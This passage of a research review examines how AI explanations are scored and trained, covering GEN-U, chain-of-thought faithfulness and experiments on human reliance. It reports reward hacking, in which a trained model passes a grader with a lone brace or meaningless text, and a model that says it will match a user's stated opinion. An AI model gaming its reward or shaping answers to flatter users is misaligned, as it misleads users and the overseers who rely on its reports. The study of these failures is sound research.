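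In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) made it harder to predict the AI's answer from knowledge of the task alone by selecting follow-up questions for which the AI and the reader model disagreed about the correct answer. A reader that gave its own answer would therefore mispredict the AI's, so it had to use the AI's reasoning to work out what the AI would do. They also compared readers that saw the reasoning with readers that saw only the AI's original answer. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the reasoning added only 1.5 points on each of two question sets, one on logic and one on ethics. Hong and Roth found much larger gains, probably in part because their readers could often answer the questions from the passage.

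It's unclear whether the small advantage of a model's own explanations means that it has some private knowledge of how it works. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* favors this view, noting that the advantage also appeared for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out hidden reasoning that they could consult when explaining themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model which gives a lot of weight to how long someone has been in a job may tend to mention this in explanations, just as it tends to use it in the next decision. Its explanations would then be informative even if it had no ability to examine how it works.

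Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of private knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Each model learned to predict itself and, in a separate run with the same amount of data, the other model. Neither predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a self-prediction advantage might appear only with more training data. They tested yes/no predictions rather than written explanations, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage in the table, but it weakens the case that self-knowledge explains that advantage.

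### Summaries and medical suggestions

So far the AI's answer has been a single word or a short phrase. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer texts. A reader can predict some of a summary's content, though not its exact wording. If an AI explains that its summaries include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, the reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony.

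The researchers split each explanation into separate points. An explanation applied to a new input only if the input contained everything the explanation referred to. Precision was then the share of the explanation's points that appeared in the AI's new text. If an explanation had four points and three appeared, precision was 0.75.

They tried this on news summaries and on answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AI. Students checked 15 explanations of each kind, with three new inputs for each:

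| Task | When GPT-4 Turbo explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before answering | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after answering | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | before answering | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | after answering | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test is better suited to tasks that depend on skill, such as summarizing, than to tasks that depend on knowledge, such as giving medical advice.

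The high precision for summaries is less impressive than it looks. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to keep its explanations abstract and warned of a heavy penalty for specific details. It also included sample explanations to imitate. One was that the summary should start with the subject's key decision and then give the reasons for its success and the main outcomes, which most people would expect of a news summary. No readers made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

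The low precision for medical suggestions is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the explanations of summaries. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained everything needed for the explanation to apply.

Good medical advice should also change when new details appear. In the researchers' example, someone who has chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly and train less hard. If they also mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the AI might instead recommend stopping the supplement. The second question still contains all the original symptoms, so the test would penalize the explanation because the advice about warming up is missing, and an AI that ignored the supplement would score better despite giving worse advice.

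Longer texts are hard to mark against a correct answer, because an article can have many good summaries and only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether a medical suggestion is sound. Marking the reader's prediction against the AI's own text avoids both problems, so that test is easier to extend to longer texts, even when people mainly want to know whether the advice is good.

### Which answer to mark against

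When readers want to learn a subject or make a better decision, their answers should be marked against the correct answer. A traveler asking about food in Casablanca loses nothing if GPT-4 later contradicts itself about pork belly. The AI's own answer matters more to people who have to supervise the AI, correct its faults or decide when to rely on it.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma 3 27B was explaining a computer program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A programmer using the function mainly needs the correct range, but a developer trying to improve Gemma needs to know that the names cause the mistake, because the same thing could happen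 with other functions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is true if they are acting on a belief about the AI, such as that it never considers race when it assesses loan applications. But the argument is too strong when the explanation makes claims about the world that people can check themselves. For medicine, the paper itself proposes that an AI should present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. A doctor can use that evidence if it is accurate and relevant, whatever led the AI to select it.

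How well readers answer questions correctly is weak evidence of how well they can predict the AI's answers, and vice versa. A high GEN-U could come from rationales like the one about the BLT, which teach people something but don't show what the AI will do next. Readers could predict an AI's answers from general knowledge of the subject, as the transfer between models suggests, and their success would then reveal little about when that AI goes wrong. They could also predict its answers because they have adopted its mistakes, which would make them worse at the task.

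Researchers could learn much more by asking each reader to give both the correct answer to every follow-up and the answer they expect from the AI. They should then report the results separately for the follow-ups that the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. When the AI is wrong, a reader who has learned about both the subject and the AI will give two different answers. An accurate AI will make few mistakes, so researchers would need to look for them deliberately.

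## When does the score mislead about usefulness?

Even if a reader model responded to every rationale exactly as a person would, GEN-U could be high for a rationale that doesn't help with the original question, or low for one that does, because the score depends only on answers to follow-up questions. Some benefits, such as making it easier to notice that the AI is wrong, don't affect those answers.

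### High scores without real help

The simplest case is a stated fact that answers every follow-up. Take the question whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and suppose that the whole rationale is "The Moscow Kremlin is a fortified complex that covers 68 acres." Readers who don't know the size of Disneyland still have to guess. But the rationale answers all five of these invented follow-ups:

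| Follow-up question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the Kremlin larger than 50 acres? | yes |
| Would the Kremlin fit inside a 60-acre park? | no |
| Does the Kremlin cover less than 100 acres? | yes |
| Is the Kremlin fortified? | yes |
| Is the Kremlin a single building? | no |

If a reader gets two of these right unaided and all five with the rationale, the scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so GEN-U is 1. Adding two rephrases of the original question would reveal the problem, because the reader would probably still get them wrong. But GEN-U would stay at 1, since three 1s outnumber two 0s and two −1s.

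If one sentence of the rationale is enough to answer a follow-up question, the question only tests whether the reader can find a fact. Researchers could detect these questions by giving the reader each sentence on its own. They could then report the score separately for questions that need two or more sentences, and also ask the reader the original question.

The score should not rate the Kremlin rationale as highly as one that gives both areas, though the rationale does have some use. People often want only to find a fact, and this rationale is half of a good one. It would be enough for a reader who already knew the size of Disneyland.

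#### Rules with exceptions

A rationale can also state a broad rule that fits the follow-ups but doesn't always hold. Suppose the original question is whether pangolins, which are covered in scales, lay eggs, and the rationale is "Pangolins are mammals, and mammals give birth to live young." This leads readers to the right answer about pangolins, bats and dolphins, but to the wrong one about platypuses and echidnas, which are mammals that lay eggs.

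A small set of follow-ups can easily miss this. If one case in ten is an exception, six follow-ups chosen at random will include no exceptions 53% of the time. If one of the six is an exception and the reader gets only that one wrong, GEN-U still won't fall to −1, because it is the most frequent of the six scores.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, found that looking for explanations can make people rely too much on rules that have exceptions. They had 240 people learn which of ten invented vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Most Daxes suited cold climates (one drove on glaciers), and most Kezes suited warm ones (one drove in jungles). Each vehicle also had its own color, so people could instead memorize that the red one was a Dax. Half the participants explained aloud why each vehicle might belong to its category, and the rest said whatever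 they were thinking.

The climate rule worked for all ten vehicles for some participants but failed for two of the ten for others. Among the second group, 52% of the people who explained never classified all ten vehicles correctly in up to 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The people who explained learned more about the climate-related features but less about the colors, which were the only completely reliable guide.

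A second experiment, with 164 participants, gave a similar result for a more familiar kind of judgment. Participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this either perfectly or with exceptions. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were perfect, but it led to more mistakes when they had exceptions.

In Williams and Lombrozo's robot experiment, people came up with their own explanations. Reading someone else's rule might be worse, because a reader who hasn't seen any cases can't notice the exceptions. But it might be better if the rationale mentions them.

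The obvious check is to include known exceptions in the follow-up questions and report the results for them separately. A rationale about pangolins would pass this check if it included both the rule that *almost all* mammals give birth to live young and the names of those that don't.

A score that rewards broad rules still has some merit. Williams and colleagues note that ignoring exceptions can help people learn a reliable pattern from noisy observations, and that in mathematics and science education the benefits of overgeneralizing may outweigh small drawbacks. Someone who believes that all mammals give birth to live young will be right about nearly every mammal. This argument is weaker when missing an exception could cause serious harm, as with a drug that is safe for most patients but dangerous for a few.

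#### Text that moves everyone to the same answer

A text that persuades readers of something false should usually get a low score. But a text that pushes readers towards "yes" will get a high score if "yes" is the right answer to most of the follow-up questions, even if it gives them no good reason to give that answer.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, showed how strongly a shared text can influence different readers. They used 100 problems that each required a calculation from a patient's medical notes. They took one model's reasoning, had another model remove any sentence that stated the answer, and gave the rest to five models in place of their own reasoning. They also tried reasoning that several models had written together, sentence by sentence.

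Agreement between pairs of models rose from 25% to 66%, but accuracy changed much less. It averaged 29% when the models had no reasoning to work from, and between 23% and 40% when they shared the same reasoning, depending on its source. Two models can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points must have been agreement on wrong answers.

Some of the reasoning clearly misled better models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the problems right with no reasoning, but only 24% with the reasoning of a much smaller model. Pal and colleagues also further trained another small model on these calculations. With its reasoning, agreement among the five models rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy did not improve (30% before the training and 29% after).

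This experiment shows that a text can have the same effect on many readers without being right, so a panel of readers all changing their answer in the same way isn't strong evidence that a rationale is good. It doesn't show how often persuasive rationales get high GEN-U scores, because it gave the same problem to new readers, whereas GEN-U gives new problems to the same kind of reader.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated reasoning from four sources. They tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement among the models, though four sources are too few to establish a pattern. Most of the researchers lacked the medical expertise to solve the problems, so they rated the texts without using them for that. Pal and colleagues warn that if the models share a bias, reasoning that works across them may not work for people.

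There is better evidence that one-sided arguments influence people. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 common-sense questions and had GPT-4o argue for and against both the correct answer and a wrong one. People rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. The wrong answers averaged about 2.8 with an argument in their favor and 1.9 with an argument against them. People can judge these arguments using their own common sense, so they may be even easier to influence on subjects they know little about.

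Arguments for the wrong answers raised people's ratings by about 0.46 compared with no argument, and models' by 0.8 to 1.0. Arguments for the *correct* answers also raised models' ratings, but lowered people's by 0.26 on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious made people doubt it. But the ratings without an argument came from an earlier study with other participants, who may have used the scale differently. This doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against.

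Researchers could check for persuasion by giving readers rationales that argue for the wrong answer. If these lower accuracy about as much as normal rationales raise it, readers are following whatever they read, and a high score depends heavily on the AI being right.

A simpler protection is to use equal numbers of follow-up questions with yes and no answers. A defender of GEN-U could also argue that persuasion does no harm when the rationale is right, and that GEN-U will penalize the same AI's persuasive rationales when they are wrong. That argument holds only if the test includes enough of the AI's mistakes.

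### Low scores despite real help

A fact can settle one question without helping with similar ones. One StrategyQA question is whether the economist Alan Greenspan has lived through at least 13 US presidents' terms. The model's rationale gave his birth year, 1926, and named 14 presidents. It omitted Calvin Coolidge and Herbert Hoover, but this doesn't affect the answer. Joshi and colleagues list the rationale as useful because people who had got the question wrong could now count the names. If the follow-up questions were the same but about other people, readers would also need those people's birth years. Many of their wrong answers would stay wrong, and GEN-U could be −1.

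Fact-checkers often need information that helps only with the claim they are checking. In an experiment on when people rely on AI, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. One AI response wrongly said yes, but it also gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million. From these figures, a reader can calculate that Brazil has only about half of the continent's people and reject the AI's answer. The same figures can't help the reader decide whether most Africans live in Nigeria.

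Similarly, when a doctor is choosing an antibiotic, a rationale that points out a penicillin allergy in the patient's record might prevent serious harm. But it wouldn't help the doctor with the next patient, so a general rule about antibiotics would get a higher score, even if it led the doctor to overlook the allergy. In the experiment with Daxes and Kezes, a vehicle's color also identified only that vehicle but was more reliable than the rule.

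Low scores like these may be fairly common in StrategyQA, where many questions combine unrelated facts about particular people and places. This could be one reason people who had read a useful rationale did so poorly on the similar-reasoning questions.

To find such cases, researchers can measure the gain on the original question as well as on the follow-ups. A large gain on the original question and none on the follow-ups could mean that the rationale contains a fact about one case, or that it leaks the answer. To tell which, they can remove any statement of the answer, as Pal and colleagues did, and test readers again. Readers could still work out the right answer about Brazil from the two population figures, but a rationale that said only "so the answer is yes" would have nothing left to help them.

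A defender of the score could reply that the researchers chose the wrong follow-up questions. They could ask about the same patient instead of other patients, such as whether amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, would be safe for her. The fact about her allergy would then get a high score. This is a good reply when someone can think of several different questions about the same case, but there may not be many about Greenspan and his presidents.

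For a rationale that changes no answers, the accuracy gain is 0 but GEN-U may be −1, so researchers would also be less likely to throw away a useful fact if they used the accuracy gain.

### Catching mistakes and deciding when to rely on the AI

GEN-U's reader never sees the AI's answer to a follow-up, so it never has to decide whether to accept that answer. People who use AI often make this decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether an easier task could predict how well explanations would support that decision.

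Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about six of them. For half of the photographs, the explanation showed four other plates that the AI considered similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized.

In the first experiment, 183 people did the proxy task, in which they learned the true percentage of fat and predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people made the decision about the fat themselves. 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI.

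| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real decisions: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task showed no difference in performance between the two kinds of explanation. In the real decisions, pictures of similar plates made people much better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. People's preferences also reversed between the tasks. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

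They suggest that the proxy task misled them because it forces people to study the explanation, whereas people who only have to make a decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation. The same concern applies to tests of human utility where people are told to use the rationale. In a small follow-up study, 11 people talked through their decisions aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight preferred the pictures, as most people had in the proxy task.

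The result doesn't apply directly to GEN-U, however, because the proxy task was to predict the AI's decision, not to answer new questions correctly. The performance results from the two tasks also differed less than the headline suggests. Overall accuracy on the real decisions didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and a difference appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the AI's mistakes. Across both kinds, 74% of decisions were correct with an explanation, compared with 68% without one.

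#### More recent experiments

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations from a current type of chatbot. In their main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult yes/no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
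|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the wrong answers so often because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was small and could be due to chance, though many earlier studies also found one. Sources on their own made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as the one about Brazil did.

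Average accuracy can hide this. If $a$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, $g$ is how much an explanation raises people's accuracy on those, and $l$ is how much it lowers their accuracy on the rest, the overall gain is

$$a\,g - (1 - a)\,l.$$

In this experiment, $g$ was 11.0 points and $l$ was 4.6. Theta was right half the time, so the explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points overall. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 9 points. The explanations would look very helpful, but people would still be slightly worse at catching mistakes.

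*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends testing explanations by their effect on people's decisions, including how often people wrongly override the AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* ran a similar test with difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged the correctness of eight AI answers, half of which were wrong. There were 25 participants for each kind of explanation.

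| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments on both sides helped people most in rejecting wrong answers. According to the paper, only these arguments improved people's judgments of both right and wrong answers, but its figures show that the summaries also improved both, by a smaller amount. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

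If the benefit is real, GEN-U might undervalue this kind of explanation. An argument against the AI's answer helps people when that answer is wrong, but it may make them doubt a right one. Palta and colleagues found that people rated correct answers about 0.7 points lower on the five-point scale after seeing arguments on both sides. An argument in favor alone also lowered the ratings, but by less. So a one-sided rationale would tend to score better when the AI is right.

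To test reliance, researchers can show people the AI's answers, make some of them wrong, and count separately how often people accept the right and the wrong ones. They could also do this with follow-up questions, by having people read a rationale for the original question and then decide which of the AI's follow-up answers to accept.

GEN-U was not meant to measure reliance, and a rationale that teaches people something could help them spot mistakes later. The exam study gives this some support. Without any explanation, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who said they couldn't solve it were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. This gap was larger than the effect of any explanation. However, the problems people knew how to solve may have been mostly the easier ones, and a rationale of a few sentences is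 too short to teach someone physics.

### Remembering later

In Joshi and colleagues' study, readers have the rationale in front of them while they answer the follow-up questions. A student in an exam or a nurse at a bedside may need to use an explanation hours or days after reading it. The score doesn't measure whether they will still remember it.

An explanation that helps people answer new questions may not help them remember the details. Williams and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Needham and Begg, in which some people tried to explain the solutions to riddle-like problems and others tried to memorize them. Those who explained were better at solving new problems of the same kind but worse at remembering the examples they had studied. If reading an explanation has the same effect as producing one, an explanation could score well because it conveys the general idea, yet leave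 people with a poor memory of the details.

A delayed test would measure how much readers retain from the rationale. Researchers could give half the readers the follow-ups immediately and the other half a week later without the rationale. They would need separate groups because answering the questions once would help readers answer them again. A third group that had never seen the rationale would show how much the readers already knew.

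A reader model can't easily replace people in this test. The rationale is either in its prompt or not, so a week's delay has no natural equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues' student models came closest to this because they had to answer without the explanations, but there is no reason to expect a language model to forget the same things as a person.

For many uses, it hardly matters whether people remember an explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together can ask again next month. Memory matters most when people have to act quickly, can't look things up, or need an explanation that is meant to teach them.

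### Readers with different backgrounds

An explanation that helps one person may be too hard for another and too obvious for a third. Suppose that a rationale explains why the sky is blue by saying that air molecules scatter short wavelengths of light more than long ones. Three readers answer six follow-ups, with these invented results:

| Reader | Right without the rationale | Right with it | GEN-U |
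|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who left school after the elementary grades | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| High-school student | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Physics graduate | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If each reader keeps their correct answers after seeing the rationale, the same rationale gets all three possible scores. You can't tell from a single score which of these readers it came from.

Some of the researchers who created GEN-U later studied this problem in *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025). They collected 13,392 questions beginning with "why" and had GPT-4 write explanations for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People then read explanations for 400 of the questions and guessed the intended level. They were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and mostly thought the explanations were for high-school readers. They were right 79% of the time for explanations that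 the researchers had picked from websites for 40 questions.

In a second study, people from each background read explanations for themselves. They said whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and, if so, whether it connected with something they already knew. They got a harder explanation if the concept wasn't new, and an easier one if it was new but didn't connect. The researchers counted an explanation as informative only if the concept was new and connected.

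Physics graduates found the graduate-level explanation informative for only 19% of the questions. Across all backgrounds, people rated explanations from websites about 20% more informative than GPT-4's in relative terms. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may do much better. Participants also only reported whether they had learned something, and the study didn't test whether they could use it. But it does show that adapting an explanation to different readers takes more than changing its length and vocabulary, since GPT-4's graduate-level explanations were longer and used rarer words than its simpler ones.

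In the exam study, even the kind of explanation that worked best seemed to depend on the reader. Among people who might have solved the problem given more time, those who saw arguments for and against the AI's answer judged it correctly 64% of the time, compared with 47% of those who saw no explanation. Among people who said they already knew how to solve it, the figures were 62% with the arguments and 80% without. Perhaps the arguments made knowledgeable people doubt themselves. But this group may have been very small, since 8 correct judgments out of 13 would give 62%.

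Researchers can show these differences by recruiting readers with different backgrounds and reporting a separate score for each group. They should measure what readers know about the subject and not rely only on level of education, because a psychology graduate may know no more physics than a high-school student.

If a company is writing for one audience, it could test the explanation only on readers from that audience. A single average is also reasonable when one explanation has to serve everyone, as on a public information page. But the score could rise because experts gain a lot while beginners become more confused, so the company would still need to know which readers the average includes.

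## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

Errors in a score do more damage in training than in a reported average, where they partly cancel out. In training, the model imitates high-scoring rationales, so if the score is too high for one kind of text, the model writes more of that text and the error grows.

Suppose that a model writes 100 rationales and then learns to write more like the ones with a high score. Twenty of them help people, and 14 of these get a high score. Four use a trick that always gets a high score without helping anyone, such as a phrase that makes the reader model answer yes. The other 76 don't help either, but 12 of them get a high score by luck. The score is therefore right about 78 of the 100 rationales. If each round of training reproduces the mix of high-scoring rationales from the round before, the percentages are:

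| Round | High score | Help people | Use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 52 | 47 | 13 |
| 2 | 71 | 62 | 25 |
| 3 | 79 | 61 | 36 |
| 4 | 83 | 54 | 45 |
| 5 | 86 | 46 | 54 |

The score rises in every round, but helpfulness peaks after the second. Anyone who watched only the score would keep training.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar result with language models that marked answers to mathematics problems. One small model marked well in ordinary tests. But when its marks were used as rewards to train another model, they began to diverge sharply from GPT-4o's after about 450 training iterations. The model being trained could pass by writing a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text.

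### Training with GEN-U

Joshi and colleagues used GEN-U to train T5-Large, the model with the fewest useful rationales on StrategyQA. They used an algorithm called Quark, which works like this:

1. The model writes two new rationales for each training question.
2. The reader models answer the follow-ups, which gives each rationale a GEN-U of 1, 0 or −1.
3. The algorithm sorts the rationales into three bins, one for each score, and attaches a different label to each bin.
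4. The model trains on the labeled rationales and learns what kind of text goes with each label.
5. After every 500 training steps, the model writes new rationales and the cycle repeats.

After training, the researchers put the label for a score of 1 in front of every question, so that the model writes the kind of rationale it learned to write for that score. Quark also adds a penalty that grows as the model's next-word probabilities move away from those of the original T5-Large. The penalty should slow the spread of a trick, but it also limits how much the rationales can improve.

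| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average GEN-U | −0.315 | −0.26 |
| Model's own accuracy | 67.03% | 65.06% |
| Useful rationales | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Not useful | 44.10% | 40.20% |
| Unsure | 40.82% | 42.79% |

The labels come from crowdworkers, who repeated the original test with the new rationales. Across 458 questions, there were about 9 more useful rationales and about 18 fewer not-useful ones after training, and the model answered about 9 fewer questions correctly. The trained model's rationales were still much less useful than GPT-3's.

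These differences could easily be due to chance. If the two sets of labels are independent samples of $n$ questions, with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

This gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points for the useful share, which rose by 2.0 points, and 3.3 points for the not-useful share, which fell by 3.9. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and neither change is that large. The rise in GEN-U is no more certain. If GEN-U values vary about as much as the crowdworkers' labels do, the standard error is about 0.05, nearly as large as the rise of 0.055.

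The model showed no sign of exploiting the score. The human equivalent of the average GEN-U, the useful share minus the not-useful share, rose from −0.29 to −0.23, about the same improvement as in GEN-U. If the model had learned tricks that worked only on the reader models, GEN-U should have risen more than the human figure. But both changes are small, and a short training run with a penalty for drifting is a weak test of whether a model will exploit the score.

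#### What a paired analysis would add

Both versions of T5-Large explained the same 458 questions, so the two sets of labels aren't independent. Researchers could compare them question by question, which would remove the noise from some questions being harder than others. Significance would then depend on how many questions changed label. The net fall of 18 not-useful rationales would be significant if no more than about 84 questions moved into or out of that category, for example 51 out and 33 in. The net rise of 9 useful rationales would be significant only if no more than about 21 questions moved, for example 15 in and 6 out.

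The useful label probably changed more often than that, because it depends partly on what people answered before they saw any rationale. If new workers happen to guess a question correctly before seeing its rationale, the label can change from useful to unsure even if the text is identical. Joshi and colleagues reused their earlier figures for the original model, so they evidently didn't have workers judge its rationales again alongside the new ones. Showing new workers either the old or the new rationale at random would separate the effect of training from differences between groups of workers.

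Another control would be to train a second copy of T5-Large with the GEN-U scores shuffled among the rationales. This would show whether any improvement came from the score or just from more training.

### Rewarding several qualities at once

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, extended Quark so that each rationale gets a separate label for each quality. They rewarded T5-Large for plausibility, avoiding repetition, answering correctly, and what they call consistency. Consistency is how much the rationale increases the probability that a reader model answers the original question correctly. It therefore closely resembles GEN-U but doesn't need follow-up questions.

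The trained model reached 65.1% accuracy on StrategyQA, up from 57.6% for a model that had only imitated GPT-3's rationales. People who saw the question and the correct answer preferred the new rationales alone in 83% of cases. But consistency rose only from −0.02 to 0.04, so the average rationale raised the reader's probability of a correct answer by four percentage points. The preference doesn't show that the new rationales are more useful to people, because nobody used them to answer questions.

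Ramnath and colleagues also tried to reward factual accuracy by asking a larger language model whether each rationale was true. The model being trained began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. The sentence is true, as the reward required, but it doesn't answer the question.

They then added the reward for avoiding repetition, which multiplies together the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are unique:

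$$\prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{unique sequences of } n \text{ words}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ words}}.$$

The repeated snow leopard sentence scores only about 0.22, but a single copy would score 1. The model then stopped repeating itself but started to leave its rationales unfinished. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped without mentioning Venus. Neither reward required the rationale to connect its facts to the question.

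### Rewarding a teacher for its student's success

A reward based on a reader's answers can have the same problem. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher model with 7 billion parameters to explain the solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The teacher saw each problem with its solution and only had to explain how to get from one to the other. A student model then read the explanation, and the teacher's reward was

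$$r = r_{\text{student}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{surprise}}.$$

The first term is high if the student assigns a high probability to the correct solution after reading the explanation. A teacher could maximize it by copying the solution, which is leakage. The second term measures how far the teacher's choice of each word departs from what the student would expect, given only the problem and the explanation so far. An answer without preceding steps is surprising, so the teacher has to lead up to it in steps that the student can follow. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

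To test the teacher, Cetin and colleagues trained new students on its explanations and gave them unseen problems in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, without any explanation to read. These are the average scores of students with 7 billion parameters:

| What the student trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek R1's reasoning, edited by another model | 46.6% |
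| Explanations from a teacher with the full reward | 49.5% |
| Explanations from a teacher without the surprise term | 34.1% |

Without the surprise term, the teacher's explanations made students do worse on new problems than if they had read none. Rewarding only the student's success on the original problem was therefore dangerous, and the harm was found by testing on new problems. The full reward produced explanations that helped with new problems, even though it never used follow-up questions. It may be possible to reward success on the original question, with some protection against copying, and keep the follow-ups for checking the result.

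The explanations also helped a much larger student than the one used to reward the teacher. This student, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 53.2% to 73.2%, slightly more than with R1's reasoning (71.5%). No people took part, and the students trained on about 17,000 long explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would learn anything from reading one.

### Training explanations to reveal the AI's answers

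Hase and Potts used a similar reward for simulatability. In their method, counterfactual simulation training, a model answers an original question and a changed version of it. A reader model receives the model's reasoning about the original and tries to predict its answer to the changed version. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning up to ten times, stopping when the reader predicts correctly. The model then trains for up to six rounds to write more like the successful texts and less like the failures.

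Many of the original questions contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the changed version left it out. In one question, a woman asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and a line at the end gave the user's opinion that it wasn't. The model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed. Before training, it reasoned that the donut was a minor matter. After training, it reasoned that the action was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its answer to match the user's view. A reader could then predict that it would answer yes without the hint.

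On a set of logic questions, the reader detected 87% of hint-influenced answers, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. A measure that combines detections and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The improvement carried over to hints and datasets left out of training, but mostly not to hints that an answer was *wrong*, for which the combined measure rose only from 53% to 57%.

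With more general follow-up questions, like those in GEN-U, readers' accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, readers who saw only the original answer improved too, so the gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than better explanations. A fifth dataset showed no gain.

One experiment suggests why general follow-ups are harder. Hase and Potts moved the hint from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect it. Several hints were possible, so the model's choice of which one to discuss was a guess. GEN-U has the same limitation. A model that explains the Moscow Kremlin's size has no information about whether a follow-up will be about its walls, so the reward may depend on luck.

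This reward also created an incentive for worse behavior. It gave extra weight to reasoning that helped a reader who would otherwise have failed, which usually happened when a hint had changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts warn that too much of this weight can make the model follow hints more often, since it would then score well by being easily influenced and disclosing the influence.

#### Confident but wrong

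Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own unexpected behavior. An investigating AI wrote the training explanations after editing prompts and measuring what changed. Each report listed causes with specific evidence, such as how often a mistake disappeared when the investigator renamed a variable. The models learned by imitating these reports and got no reward from readers.

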